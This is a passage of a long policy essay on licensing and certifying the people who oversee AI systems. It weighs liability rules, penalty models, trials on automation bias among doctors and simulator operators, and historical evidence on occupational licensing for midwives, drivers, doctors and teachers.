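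Certification fits Laux's approach if it expires, because a regulator that retests people every two years assumes that some of them will have got worse. The approach is weaker against Green's second step, since a well-designed committee can still make a bad algorithm look respectable. An agency could address this by applying Green's tests before adopting an algorithm and Laux's precautions afterwards.

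### Matching liability to control

Another reply is to change who is held responsible. The UK gives the "user-in-charge" of a self-driving car immunity for how the car drives, and makes a company responsible instead. Overseers at work could have similar protection whenever they lacked the time, information or authority to prevent the harm.

Htin would reach a similar result through the ordinary law of negligence. American courts sometimes use a test named after the judge Learned Hand, under which someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

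*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a second person in a test car costs $60,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a death by one percentage point. If a court values the loss at $10 million, the expected saving is $100,000 a year, so leaving out the second person is negligent. Watching the video from cameras Uber had already installed would have cost far less.

The test gives odd results when courts apply it to the overseer. Htin points out that if a hospital buys software because it detects patterns that doctors can't, a doctor has no practical way to verify its output, so the burden of doing so is close to infinite. Htin therefore puts the main duties on organisations. A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in charge of a system without designing the work around human limits. In high-stakes work, that could mean having people record their own reasoning before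 they see the system's answer, showing them when it is handling unfamiliar kinds of cases, and training them on its failures. A court following this approach would ask how many cases the overseer had that day and what was on the screen. It would judge a caseworker with five minutes per claim by what a careful person could find in that time.

Developers would be presumed negligent after unexplained harm unless they could show they had followed a recognised standard such as NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. This is the least convincing part of the proposal, because an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor doesn't measure how often a product is wrong. The defence would give companies the same kind of paper protection that critics dislike in personal certificates.

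Overseers also need protection when they do intervene. After the Tempe crash, Uber let any employee in the self-driving division report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop. Under an older arrangement in aviation, pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations to a system run by NASA can generally avoid a fine or suspension. Neither scheme covers deliberate rule-breaking, nor should it. An operator who streams television while driving should still be held responsible, and so should managers who had the video and didn't watch it.

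### How large should the penalty be?

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* formally models penalties and human oversight, but the penalties fall on companies. The firms in the model sell expert work done with AI, such as audits or scan readings, and clients can't see whether a firm still employs people able to catch the AI's errors. A firm that does can signal this credibly by promising to pay if the work fails, because that promise would be too expensive for a firm without such people.

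The promise has to be larger than the loss, since clients can't always prove a failure. If the job is worth *v* and the client can prove a failure with probability *θ*, the payment *L* must satisfy:

*L* ≥ *v* / *θ*

In one of the model's cases, clients could normally prove 85% of failures, but the firm checks its work with an AI related to the one that produced it, which cuts the figure by 40%. That leaves *θ*, the share of failures clients can prove, at 0.51, so the firm must promise about £196,000 on a £100,000 job. The firm must also be able to pay, and a court must be willing to enforce the clause.

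English courts can enforce a payment above the actual loss if it is proportionate to a legitimate interest. The model assumes that they would recognise human oversight as such an interest only where promises to make such payments distinguish good firms from bad ones. Enforcement and the promises' effectiveness therefore depend on each other. With the model's figures for England, expectations settle at four times the loss if they start above 1.77 times, and at the loss alone if they start below it. If insurers withdrew for long enough and firms could cover only 1.5 times the value of a job, expectations would fall to the lower level and stay there even after the insurance returned.

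A proof checker has verified the logic behind that last result, so the doubts are about its assumptions. The author, Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, says he knows of no court that has recognised this interest. The English figure of four comes from one dispute over a default interest rate. The result also assumes that firms either maintain their human expertise or abandon it, whereas a real firm might let it decline. Firms could also rewrite the promise as a price adjustment, which the English rule on penalties doesn't cover.

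The model therefore doesn't show how heavily to punish an individual. It addresses the danger that a penalty will be too small to be convincing, whereas the danger for overseers is a penalty so large that they work defensively or leave. To capture that, a model would have to include a person who decides how carefully to look and when to override, and this one doesn't. Its limit on what a firm can pay applies to individuals too, however. Few caseworkers or radiologists could pay for a wrongful death from their savings, so beyond a certain point a larger fine doesn't deter them any more. Prison or the loss of a licence would still frighten them, but a radiologist who feared prison for one missed bleed might call every doubtful scan urgent, and the patients with real bleeds would wait longer.

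## Do training and expertise help people catch AI errors?

Fear of prison or of losing a licence improves oversight only if a careful person could catch the error. Supporters of personal licences think training and examinations produce people who can, but Green doubts it. The cleanest test would be to give trained and untrained people the same wrong advice from the same system and count how many in each group accept it. Researchers have run close versions of this test in medicine and in simulated control rooms.

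Psychologists divide automation bias into commission errors, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. Training can reduce one kind without reducing the other.

### Doctors who had taken an AI course

Between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, was open only to doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The researchers left these recommendations unchanged for half of the doctors and inserted errors into three of the six for the other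 half.

Three assessors who didn't know each doctor's group scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors offered sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed advice on three cases averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Half the advice in the second group was sound, so the gap on the three flawed cases was probably about twice as large. Only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the flawed advice presumably lowered the scores of those who did by more than the averages suggest.

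A 20-hour course clearly doesn't make doctors immune to bad advice. It may still have helped them, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. Doctors without the course might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost more, such as 30. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, has the same limitation because all of them had trained in AI.

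Qazi and colleagues also had no group working without AI. Part of the gap therefore comes from the help that the second group missed on three cases, rather than from damage by the errors, although the researchers attributed all of it to automation bias. Other experiments do show damage. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a randomised study of hospital clinicians from 13 American states, in which systematically biased AI lowered their accuracy and image-based explanations didn't prevent this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below its level without AI.

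*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from June 2026, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw two cues on screen: ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light for each case showing the recommendation's average accuracy rating from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

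Everyone in that trial had AI training, so the traffic light provided a benefit that the training had not. But the result may overstate how well the light works, because the researchers had planted the errors themselves, and three unrelated models could probably spot them. If all the models shared a misconception, the light would turn green despite the error.

A certificate from a course like the one in Pakistan would give a hospital evidence that a doctor had learned about AI's weaknesses, but neither trial shows whether that doctor would catch more errors than a colleague who had not taken the course.

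### Skill in the job itself

The evidence is better on ordinary professional skill, which a radiologist's existing qualifications already cover. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn ligaments on knee MRI scans. Each judged the same 200 knees twice, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%.

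The clinicians still made 290 errors with AI, and the researchers attributed 132 of these (45.5%) to automation bias, because the clinician had been right alone and then agreed with a wrong AI diagnosis. That percentage sounds worse than it is. The AI also corrected 833 of the clinicians' own mistakes, about six for each one it caused. The results varied a lot with expertise:

| | Specialists | Specialists in training | Other orthopaedic doctors |
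|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clinicians | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| Accuracy alone | 96.5% | 89.8% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy with AI | 98.2% | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Own errors that AI corrected, per person | 4.4 | 15.7 | 36.1 |
| Right answers that AI spoiled, per person | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.5 |

On the scans the AI got wrong, the clinicians were right about 77% of the time on their own and about 67% of the time after seeing its diagnosis. Some of that ten-point drop may be chance, since doctors who reread a difficult scan two weeks later sometimes change their minds anyway.

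Before the experiment, the researchers explained what the AI's confidence levels meant, showed the clinicians examples of right and wrong diagnoses, and warned them not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low. The AI still misled them most often when its confidence was low. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. The clinicians knew that the AI made mistakes, so they would probably have passed a written certification test on automation bias.

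The researchers also estimated what would happen if the software hid its diagnosis for the 16 scans on which it was most likely to mislead. The errors they attributed to automation bias would fall from 132 to 77, but total errors only from 290 to 265. The estimate comes from a simulation on data they had already collected, so it may be optimistic.

Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in 2023, in an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

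When the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped a good deal, but the very experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

These figures compare results after wrong suggestions with results after right ones, so they overstate the harm relative to having no AI. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong on 30% of scans. Still, the difference from the knee experiment is large, possibly because a BI-RADS rating is harder to check than a torn ligament. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

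*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found a large difference by seniority among 20 trainee radiologists who judged written breast-imaging cases. The senior trainees' odds of automation bias were 0.09 times the juniors' odds. For example, if juniors followed half of the misleading estimates, seniors would follow about 8%. The sample was small and the trainees read descriptions instead of images, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

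These experiments suggest that professional qualifications better predict who will catch an AI's errors than a course about AI does. But researchers can't randomly assign people ten years of experience, and those who stay in a specialty that long may have been better at it from the start.

### Warnings and rehearsed failures

Some of the best evidence on training for oversight comes from a spacecraft simulation at the Berlin Institute of Technology. The participants, mostly engineering students, supervised the spacecraft's life-support system with help from an automated aid. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

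Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience of the aid's failures. They told 24 students that a diagnostic aid might fail and that they should cross-check the system. During practice, the aid caught all ten faults for half of the students and missed two of the ten for the other half. The experimenter then told each student how many faults they had detected.

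In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% also missed it, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced such failures during practice. With one student excluded, these are probably eight out of ten people and two out of eleven, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

When the aid missed another fault later in the test, only 22.2% of the warned students also missed it. They had learned about as much from a single real failure as the others had from practice. Overseers may learn this lesson from either, but training can let them learn it before a patient is involved.

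Practising on missed alarms taught students to watch for missed alarms but did little to help them catch a wrong diagnosis. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of all the students followed its advice, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues report the reverse from an earlier experiment in the series, where students who had met wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but paid no more attention to the system while the aid was silent. A course for radiologists who use iScreen would therefore need to include both false flags and missed bleeds, and a certificate should record which kinds of failure the holder has practised.

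Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), ran a larger experiment that resembles a certification scheme more closely. Each of the 88 students first had to pass a 45-minute test of finding faults without the aid. The researchers then warned them to cross-check every diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail (20.4%) followed the advice, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one wrong diagnosis at the start (4.5%).

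All of these students had shown that they could do the job unaided and had heard the warning, yet one in five of those who had not experienced a failure accepted the wrong answer. Every student would have qualified for a certificate based on a competence test and a lecture. Experiencing one early failure seems to have cut the risk of this error by about three-quarters, but the estimate is rough because there were only 11 errors in total.

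It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Trust in the aid partly recovered as it kept giving correct diagnoses, and the longest sessions took two hours, whereas an overseer might go months between AI failures.

Reichenbach and colleagues also looked at how the 11 students had gone wrong. Six had not checked all the readings they needed. The other five had opened them all, but four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. Employers therefore can't rely on logs of opened files to show that an overseer has taken in the contents. The benefits office's rule that overseers write down a first view would reveal more, because someone has to read a file to say anything sensible about it.

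Warnings and lectures without practice have had mixed results. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In 2001, Mosier and colleagues tried similar training on professional aircrews and found no effect. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as beginners.

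Manzey worked on both the review and the Berlin experiments, and their findings conflict less than they seem to. Practice with failures made errors rarer in the simulator but didn't eliminate them. That gives regulators some reason to require such practice if they would accept fewer errors rather than a guarantee of none.

Medical educators have begun to combine teaching about AI with practice using it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. A trial would need a lecture-only group to show which part of such a course was worth certifying.

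### A second person, and someone to answer to

Adding a second overseer, as the EU's rule on face matches requires, may not catch more errors. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared students who worked alone on a simulated flying task with students in crews of two. The crews were just as likely as students working alone to miss problems that the automation had not flagged and to follow its directions when other instruments contradicted them. The 2001 experiment found that automation bias persisted in professional aircrews too.

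Two checkers are much better than one only if their mistakes are independent. If each independently misses 20% of the AI's errors, only 4% will get past both. If the second person just agrees with the first, 20% still will. The crews shared a task and a set of displays, so their result raises concern about that arrangement but does not directly test the EU rule, which requires two separate verifications.

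People's checks may be more independent if they form their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. Explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect on physicians when the explanations came first. Two certified radiologists who both start from the AI's answer may therefore provide less protection than one would expect from two certified readers. Having each of them read the scan first would take longer, and hospitals usually buy the software to save time.

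In another experiment in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists accountability, along with the task and the interface, among the factors that seem to affect how large and persistent the bias is.

But reminding people of their responsibility may not be enough. In a hiring study described by BrainFacts, telling people that the final decision was theirs did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did. Detailed ratings give people more to verify, and *Check the box!*, an article on AI in hiring, found that decision quality depended on how intensively people verified the AI's output.

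These results conflict less if what matters is whether people expect to have to explain their decisions. A recruiter who is told "you are responsible" can carry on as before, but one who expects questions about particular candidates has a reason to open their files. If that is right, a licence would improve attention only if somebody regularly reviewed its holder's decisions, and an employer could review unlicensed staff's decisions too. The reviews would have to cover accuracy as well as speed, since an overseer judged mainly on the number of cases closed has a reason to agree with the software.

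### When checking makes the result worse

Overseers can also err by rejecting a correct output, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the emergency pumps. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

Medical Economics reports that when AI outperformed people, adding a person to double-check its work lowered performance significantly. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone or the best clinicians. One suggested cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override software even after learning it is more accurate. About 75% of studies of algorithm aversion found it, and it was strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors.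 Experience helps protect radiologists from bad advice, but it may also make them more likely to dismiss good advice.

Even a low rate of wrongly overruling correct outputs can cancel the benefit of catching errors. Suppose an AI system is right on 950 of 1,000 cases. An overseer who catches half of its 50 errors leaves 25. If the same overseer wrongly overrules 3% of the correct outputs, that adds about 28 new errors. The total is then 53, slightly more than the 50 there would be with no overseer. The comparison changes if some errors are more serious than others. Most hospitals, for example, would accept several unnecessary second readings to avoid one missed bleed.

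Gaube and colleagues distinguish catching errors from "synergy", in which people intervene on wrong outputs, trust right ones and ideally do better than either people or AI could alone. Clinicians and AI achieved this in the knee experiment, where the AI alone was right about 91% of the time, the clinicians alone 87.2%, and the two together 96.4%. Even the doctors who were much less accurate than the AI outperformed it when they used it. Human checking can therefore improve on the AI's accuracy, but an organisation has to measure whether it does so with its own staff and software.

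A certification exam made up only of AI errors would therefore be a poor one, because a candidate could pass by rejecting everything. The exam also needs correct outputs, preferably in roughly the proportion the overseer will see at work, though that would make it long if the software is rarely wrong.

### What a certificate could tell an employer

The evidence is much stronger for some of the claims behind certification than for others:

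| Claim | Evidence | What it implies for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI advice misleads trained and experienced people | Strong: experiments in several fields, with different systems | No certificate can promise that its holder will catch an error |
| Skill in the underlying job reduces the effect | Fairly good, but no one can assign experience at random | Require competence without AI first |
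| Practice with failures works better than a warning | A few experiments from one Berlin laboratory, with students, over hours | Include every important kind of failure |
| Answering for accuracy reduces automation bias | One experiment with students; the hiring study found no benefit from stressing responsibility | Review holders' decisions after certifying them |
| A course about AI helps doctors catch its errors | Untested in the recent trials, which trained everyone | Treat it as evidence of knowledge only |
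| Certified overseers catch more errors in live use than uncertified ones | Apparently untested | Unknown |

The last row is the most important for anyone who wants to license overseers, and the gap there is partly due to the difficulty of making a fair comparison. If an employer compares staff who hold a voluntary certificate with those who don't, the results may be skewed because careful people may be more likely to apply for one. An employer could run a fairer trial by choosing at random which staff take the course and examination this year and which wait until next year, then planting the same errors in both groups' ordinary work, with a safeguard to stop any of them from reaching a patient or claimant.

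A trial of certification would also have to be bigger than most experiments so far. If 20% of uncertified overseers accepted a planted error and certification halved that, a trial with one planted error per person would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting several errors per person would reduce that number, but too many would teach both groups to expect errors, and the trial would then measure how people behave when they know the software is unreliable. A large hospital network could probably run such a trial, but a single hospital with a dozen neuroradiologists couldn't.

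## Does licensing people improve safety, and at what cost?

Nobody seems to have run a trial of licensing for AI oversight, so the best evidence comes from older occupations. Careful people may be more likely to get a licence, so the better studies use the dates on which licensing laws changed. If deaths fall in states that introduce a licence but not in other states over the same years, the licence is a plausible cause.

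### Midwives and childbed fever

The strongest evidence for licensing comes from American midwives. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) used death records from 1900 to 1940, when about 650 women died for every 100,000 births. For 18 states, the records cover years before and after midwives needed a licence. Maternal deaths fell by 7–8% after the requirement began, or about one death fewer for every 2,300 births. Midwives attended roughly 40% of births before the First World War, so deaths among their patients may have fallen by about 18%.

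Deaths that midwives could not have affected, such as those from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, barely changed when states began licensing midwives. This makes it less likely that maternal deaths fell because those states were also teaching everyone about germs. Maternal deaths had not already started falling faster in those states before the laws came in.

The estimated fall in deaths was still about 6% after 1919, which is harder to explain because midwives attended only about one birth in eight by 1935. For licensing to have had that effect in 1935, it would have had to cut deaths at those births by nearly half. That is possible, since a Swedish study found a similar effect from trained midwives, but it is a large effect to attribute to licensing.

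Many of the licences required very little. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and willingness to call a doctor, and set no examination. In states with only such basic requirements, deaths fell by about 5%, and states that added an examination did no better. Requiring graduation from a midwifery school may have helped more, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. Enforcement may also have mattered. Deaths fell by about 9% in cities, where officials reportedly applied the laws more strictly, and by under 4% elsewhere, which could be chance.

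Even a weak licence could save lives because midwives had a few simple rules to learn: keep clean, don't intervene unnecessarily, and call a doctor when labour goes wrong. Nobody has found a practice for AI overseers that is as simple and effective. Practice with the system's own failures is probably the nearest candidate, but the evidence for it comes from about a hundred students in Berlin.

The midwife laws also regulated a job that had been open to anyone. Tightening an existing licence seems to achieve less. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of US Air Force recruits, which found that recruits from states with strict dentist licensing had no better teeth than the rest, although basic dental care cost more there. Licensing midwives has had a different effect in modern America. Kiser examined births from 1989 to 2021 and found that when states licensed midwives who were not nurses, home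 births rose by 20–30%, with little sign of change in the health of mothers or babies.

Radiologists already hold a medical licence, so an AI licence would be an additional requirement, and dentists are the closer comparison. Remote assistants for driverless cars are more like midwives in 1900.

### New drivers

Graduated driving licences let beginners drive only under supervision at first, then alone with restrictions, and finally without restrictions. *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (Masten, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) pooled 14 American studies. The laws were associated with 16% fewer crashes among 16-year-olds and 11% fewer among 17-year-olds, but no reliable change among 18- or 19-year-olds.

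Much of that gain may come from keeping teenagers off the road. Moore and Morris (2022), in *Shaping the Habits of Teen Drivers*, report that American crashes fell mainly because fewer teenagers got licences, and that the benefit ended with the restrictions. The national study described in *Stronger teen graduated driver licensing program show mixed results* (2011) found an increase in fatal crashes among 18-year-olds, possibly because they had less practice driving alone. Another possible explanation, raised in *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20*, is that some people wait until 18 to get a licence because most states' restrictions no longer apply to them.

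In Ohio, new drivers licensed at 18, who were exempt from the compulsory training and the graduated rules, crashed more in their first year than those licensed at 16 or 17, according to *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*. That fits the second explanation, but the researchers had no data on how far anyone drove.

Moore and Morris studied a narrower rule in New South Wales, Australia. From July 2007, first-year drivers could not carry more than one passenger under 21 between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. Such trips had accounted for under 3% of first-year drivers' crashes but 18% of the deaths. The researchers compared night-time crashes involving several passengers with similar daytime ones, since safer cars or better roads would affect both. The targeted crashes fell by 57%, and hospitalisations and deaths by 58%. The rule didn't reduce the number of people getting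 licences, and some of the benefit lasted into the second and third years of driving, when the ban no longer applied.

The young drivers made fewer of the dangerous trips and continued to do so, but they don't seem to have become more skilful. New South Wales also raised compulsory supervised practice from 50 hours to 120 that month, and two other studies found no effect on crashes from this increase. The American study *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* likewise found that night and passenger limits were associated with fewer fatal crashes, while extra practice hours made no clear difference.

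For AI oversight, this suggests that limits on what new overseers may do could matter more than another day of training. A hospital could keep new overseers off solo night shifts for a year, at little cost if it has enough staff. Northern Ireland introduced a graduated driver licence on 1 October 2026, with a learning period of at least six months and limits on carrying young passengers at night, according to LBC's *What is the graduated driver licence in Northern Ireland* (2026). The rules don't apply in the rest of the UK, so researchers will have a comparison group.

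License renewal rules can also help, at least for some drivers. In *Driver license renewal policies and fatal crash involvement rates of older drivers*, Tefft (2014) found that requiring in-person renewal was associated with a 31% fall in fatal crash involvement among people aged 85 and over, relative to drivers aged 40–54. The rates are per head of population, so some of the fall may reflect people who stopped driving.

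### Doctors and teachers

American doctors need a state licence. Board certification in a specialty is legally voluntary, though many hospitals require it. In a 2002 review led by Lisa Sharp, certified doctors' patients had better outcomes in 16 of 33 findings, worse outcomes in three and no different outcomes in 14. A Pennsylvania study by John Norcini and colleagues from the same year found that heart-attack patients were 19% less likely to die if their doctor was certified. But better doctors may be more likely to seek certification, or to work in better hospitals.

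Internists (specialists in adult medicine) who certified before 1990 kept their certificates for life, while later ones had to renew every ten years. This allowed a fairer test of renewal, and in 2014 Bradley Gray and colleagues compared doctors certified in 1989 with those certified in 1991. The renewal requirement made no difference to hospital admissions that good outpatient care should prevent, but the cost of care grew slightly more slowly for patients whose doctors had to renew.

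The examination does seem to measure something useful. In 2024 Gray and colleagues studied about 6,900 newly trained hospital doctors. Patients of doctors who had scored in the top quarter on the certification examination were 8% less likely to die within a week of admission than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. Ratings by the doctors' training programmes didn't predict deaths. Some of the researchers work for the board that sets the examination, but the result is a reason to doubt that an employer can identify its best overseers by impression.

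The results for teachers are more discouraging. *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (Angrist and Guryan, 2003) compared school districts as states introduced compulsory tests at different times. The tests raised teachers' pay by 3–5%, but new teachers did not come from more selective colleges. The tests also lowered the share of new teachers who were Hispanic by about two percentage points, a large effect given that the share was 5% in 1999–2000. However, the selectivity of a teacher's college is a poor measure of how well they teach, and many other studies find that teachers with higher test scores get better results in mathematics.

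A licence for AI overseers could require a practical examination instead of a written one, but evidence from teaching suggests that this might not improve performance. From 2014, some US states required trainee teachers to pass the edTPA, a semester-long assessment that includes lesson plans and classroom videos. Bobby Chung and Jian Zou, in a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimate that the requirement cut the number of teaching graduates by 9–11% and did not improve pupils' test scores. New teachers who had taken the edTPA felt less prepared, possibly because it distracted them from their classroom training.

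### What a licence costs

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) compared occupations that some American states license and others do not. Licensing raised wages and reduced employment. Customers valued licensed workers more, but this offset only 80% of the increase in prices. Higher wages covered only 60% of what it cost workers to qualify. Licensing reduced the occupation's surplus, the net benefit to workers and customers, by about 12%, and workers bore 70% of that loss.

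That is a serious argument against licensing interior designers, but a weaker one against licensing people who do dangerous work. The Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license* notes that the analysis reveals little about occupations such as medicine, where every state requires a licence. The analysis also measures quality by what customers will pay. A pedestrian doesn't choose or pay the assistant who advises a driverless car, and a benefits claimant doesn't choose the caseworker, so those prices would hardly reflect their safety.

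Licensing can also reduce safety by leaving too few people to do the work. Law and Marks (2026), in *Teacher Shortages*, found that tougher tests reduced enrolment in teacher training and the number of new licences, and that states then reported more shortages. In Germany, Bitkom makes a similar complaint about requiring engineering qualifications for technical supervisors. Suppose a licence cut the supply of benefits-fraud overseers by a tenth, about as much as the edTPA cut teaching graduates. If the number of flagged claims stayed the same, the 30 minutes for each claim would fall to 27. The licence would have to improve the remaining overseers' work enough to make up for the lost time.

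Slow certification can prolong a staff shortage, as it has in American air traffic control. In 2025 the United States had about 10,800 fully certified controllers, roughly 3,500 fewer than the Federal Aviation Administration wanted. The pandemic and government shutdowns, which interrupted hiring and training, contributed more to the shortage than licensing did. But the agency can't make up the lost years quickly, because recruits typically need two years or more to qualify fully and around three in ten don't get through the academy. Meanwhile many controllers work six-day weeks, and exhaustion can reduce the safety benefit of screening out weak candidates.

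### Would it work for AI overseers?

Licensing seems to have worked best where officials could observe the behaviour they wanted. In New York City, inspectors could visit a midwife's home and examine her equipment at any time, and in New South Wales, police can count the passengers in a car. Good teaching is harder to recognise, which may be why teacher licensing tests achieved so little. AI oversight falls between these cases, because an examiner can count the errors a candidate catches but can't observe how carefully that person will check for errors after six uneventful months.

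Licensing also works better when mistakes come to light and investigators can trace them to someone. A midwife was usually the only attendant at a home birth, and a crash report names the driver. A missed brain bleed often becomes obvious when the patient gets worse, but people seldom notice when a job applicant is wrongly rejected. In military targeting, as at Minab, so many people may handle a decision that investigators struggle to identify who made the error.

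The harm from failure also has to be serious enough to justify the expense of licensing, as it is for brain scans, targeting and some decisions that driverless cars hand over to people.

Finally, someone must be able to stop bad performers from working. Under the EU's AI Act, no regulator can bar a careless overseer from taking the same job elsewhere. A licence would fix that if the regulator hears about mistakes and acts on them. The weaker results for midwives outside the cities suggest that an unenforced licence does little.

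Recruiters who check CV-sifting software are therefore poor candidates for a licence, because almost nobody finds out when they are wrong. Radiologists meet most of the conditions but already have a licence, so another may add little. The best candidates are probably remote assistants who answer safety-critical questions for driverless cars. They have no personal licence for that work, one person often gives the answer, the company can record it, and a wrong answer can kill. They are also few in number (Waymo has about 70 on duty at a time), so examining them all would be cheap compared with licensing every recruiter in Europe.

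### Who should certify?

Anyone who could certify overseers has some reason to do it badly:

| Certifier | Main advantage | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| State | Can ban people from the job, whoever employs them | May want the industry to grow, or may itself be the employer |
| Employer | Knows the work and can retest quickly | Needs to fill the post, as British trading firms do when they certify their own staff |
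| Vendor | Knows most about how the system fails | Sells more if the training is short and the failures look rare |
| Professional body | Understands the skill | Members earn more when entry is difficult, and the body may depend on examination fees |

The vendor is the worst choice to run the examination alone, because it can lose money if operators need more training. Boeing, for example, stood to lose money if 737 MAX pilots needed simulator training. A vendor should still have to supply the examiner with cases its system gets wrong, because nobody else has as many.

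Professional bodies can cite safety to keep out competitors. Anderson and colleagues describe how American doctors blamed midwives for childbed fever, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors died more often than those attended by trained midwives. Licensing midwives seems to have saved lives anyway, so a self-interested campaign can still produce a useful rule. But if radiologists alone decided who could oversee scan-reading software, they might well restrict the role to themselves.

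Licensing looks safer when no single body controls all of it. The employer could train its overseers, an independent body could examine them, and the state could keep the power to suspend them. This would cost more than employer certification and would need examiners who understand the systems, of whom there are presumably few. It would also need adjusting where the government is the employer. The Federal Aviation Administration trains, certifies and employs most American air traffic controllers, so it judges whether trainees are ready while it is thousands of controllers short. A defence ministry that licensed its own targeting staff would have a similar conflict of interest and would need examiners from outside its chain of command.

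## How people who oversee AI could be tested and retested

Whoever certifies overseers will need a test that shows who catches an AI system's errors and who doesn't. The certificates now sold to AI professionals don't include one. Airports have used a similar test for years: they project images of guns and bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags and count how many the security staff notice.

### What the AI certificates examine

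The IAPP, an international association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, awards a certificate called Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, awards one called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) to people who already hold an auditing or accounting qualification.

| | AIGP | AAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | 100 multiple-choice questions in three hours | 90 multiple-choice questions in two and a half hours |
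| Subjects | Principles of AI governance, laws and standards, developing AI, using AI | Governance and risk, AI operations, audit methods |
| To keep it | 20 education credits, plus a fee or membership | 10 hours of AI education a year |
| Accredited under ISO/IEC 17024? | No | Not among those ISACA lists as accredited |

Both examinations test knowledge. Two sample questions in IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) cover the main purpose of an AI impact assessment and the measurements a company should track once a model is in use. Some questions use case studies, but these are also multiple choice. Candidates never have to look at an AI system's output and decide whether it is wrong.

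The AAIA comes slightly closer, since ISACA's exam guide lists supervising an AI system's outputs and decisions as one of seven topics under AI operations. But only the total score counts, so a candidate could get every question on that topic wrong and still pass. The commission on Three Mile Island found a similar weakness in the exams that reactor operators took in the 1970s.

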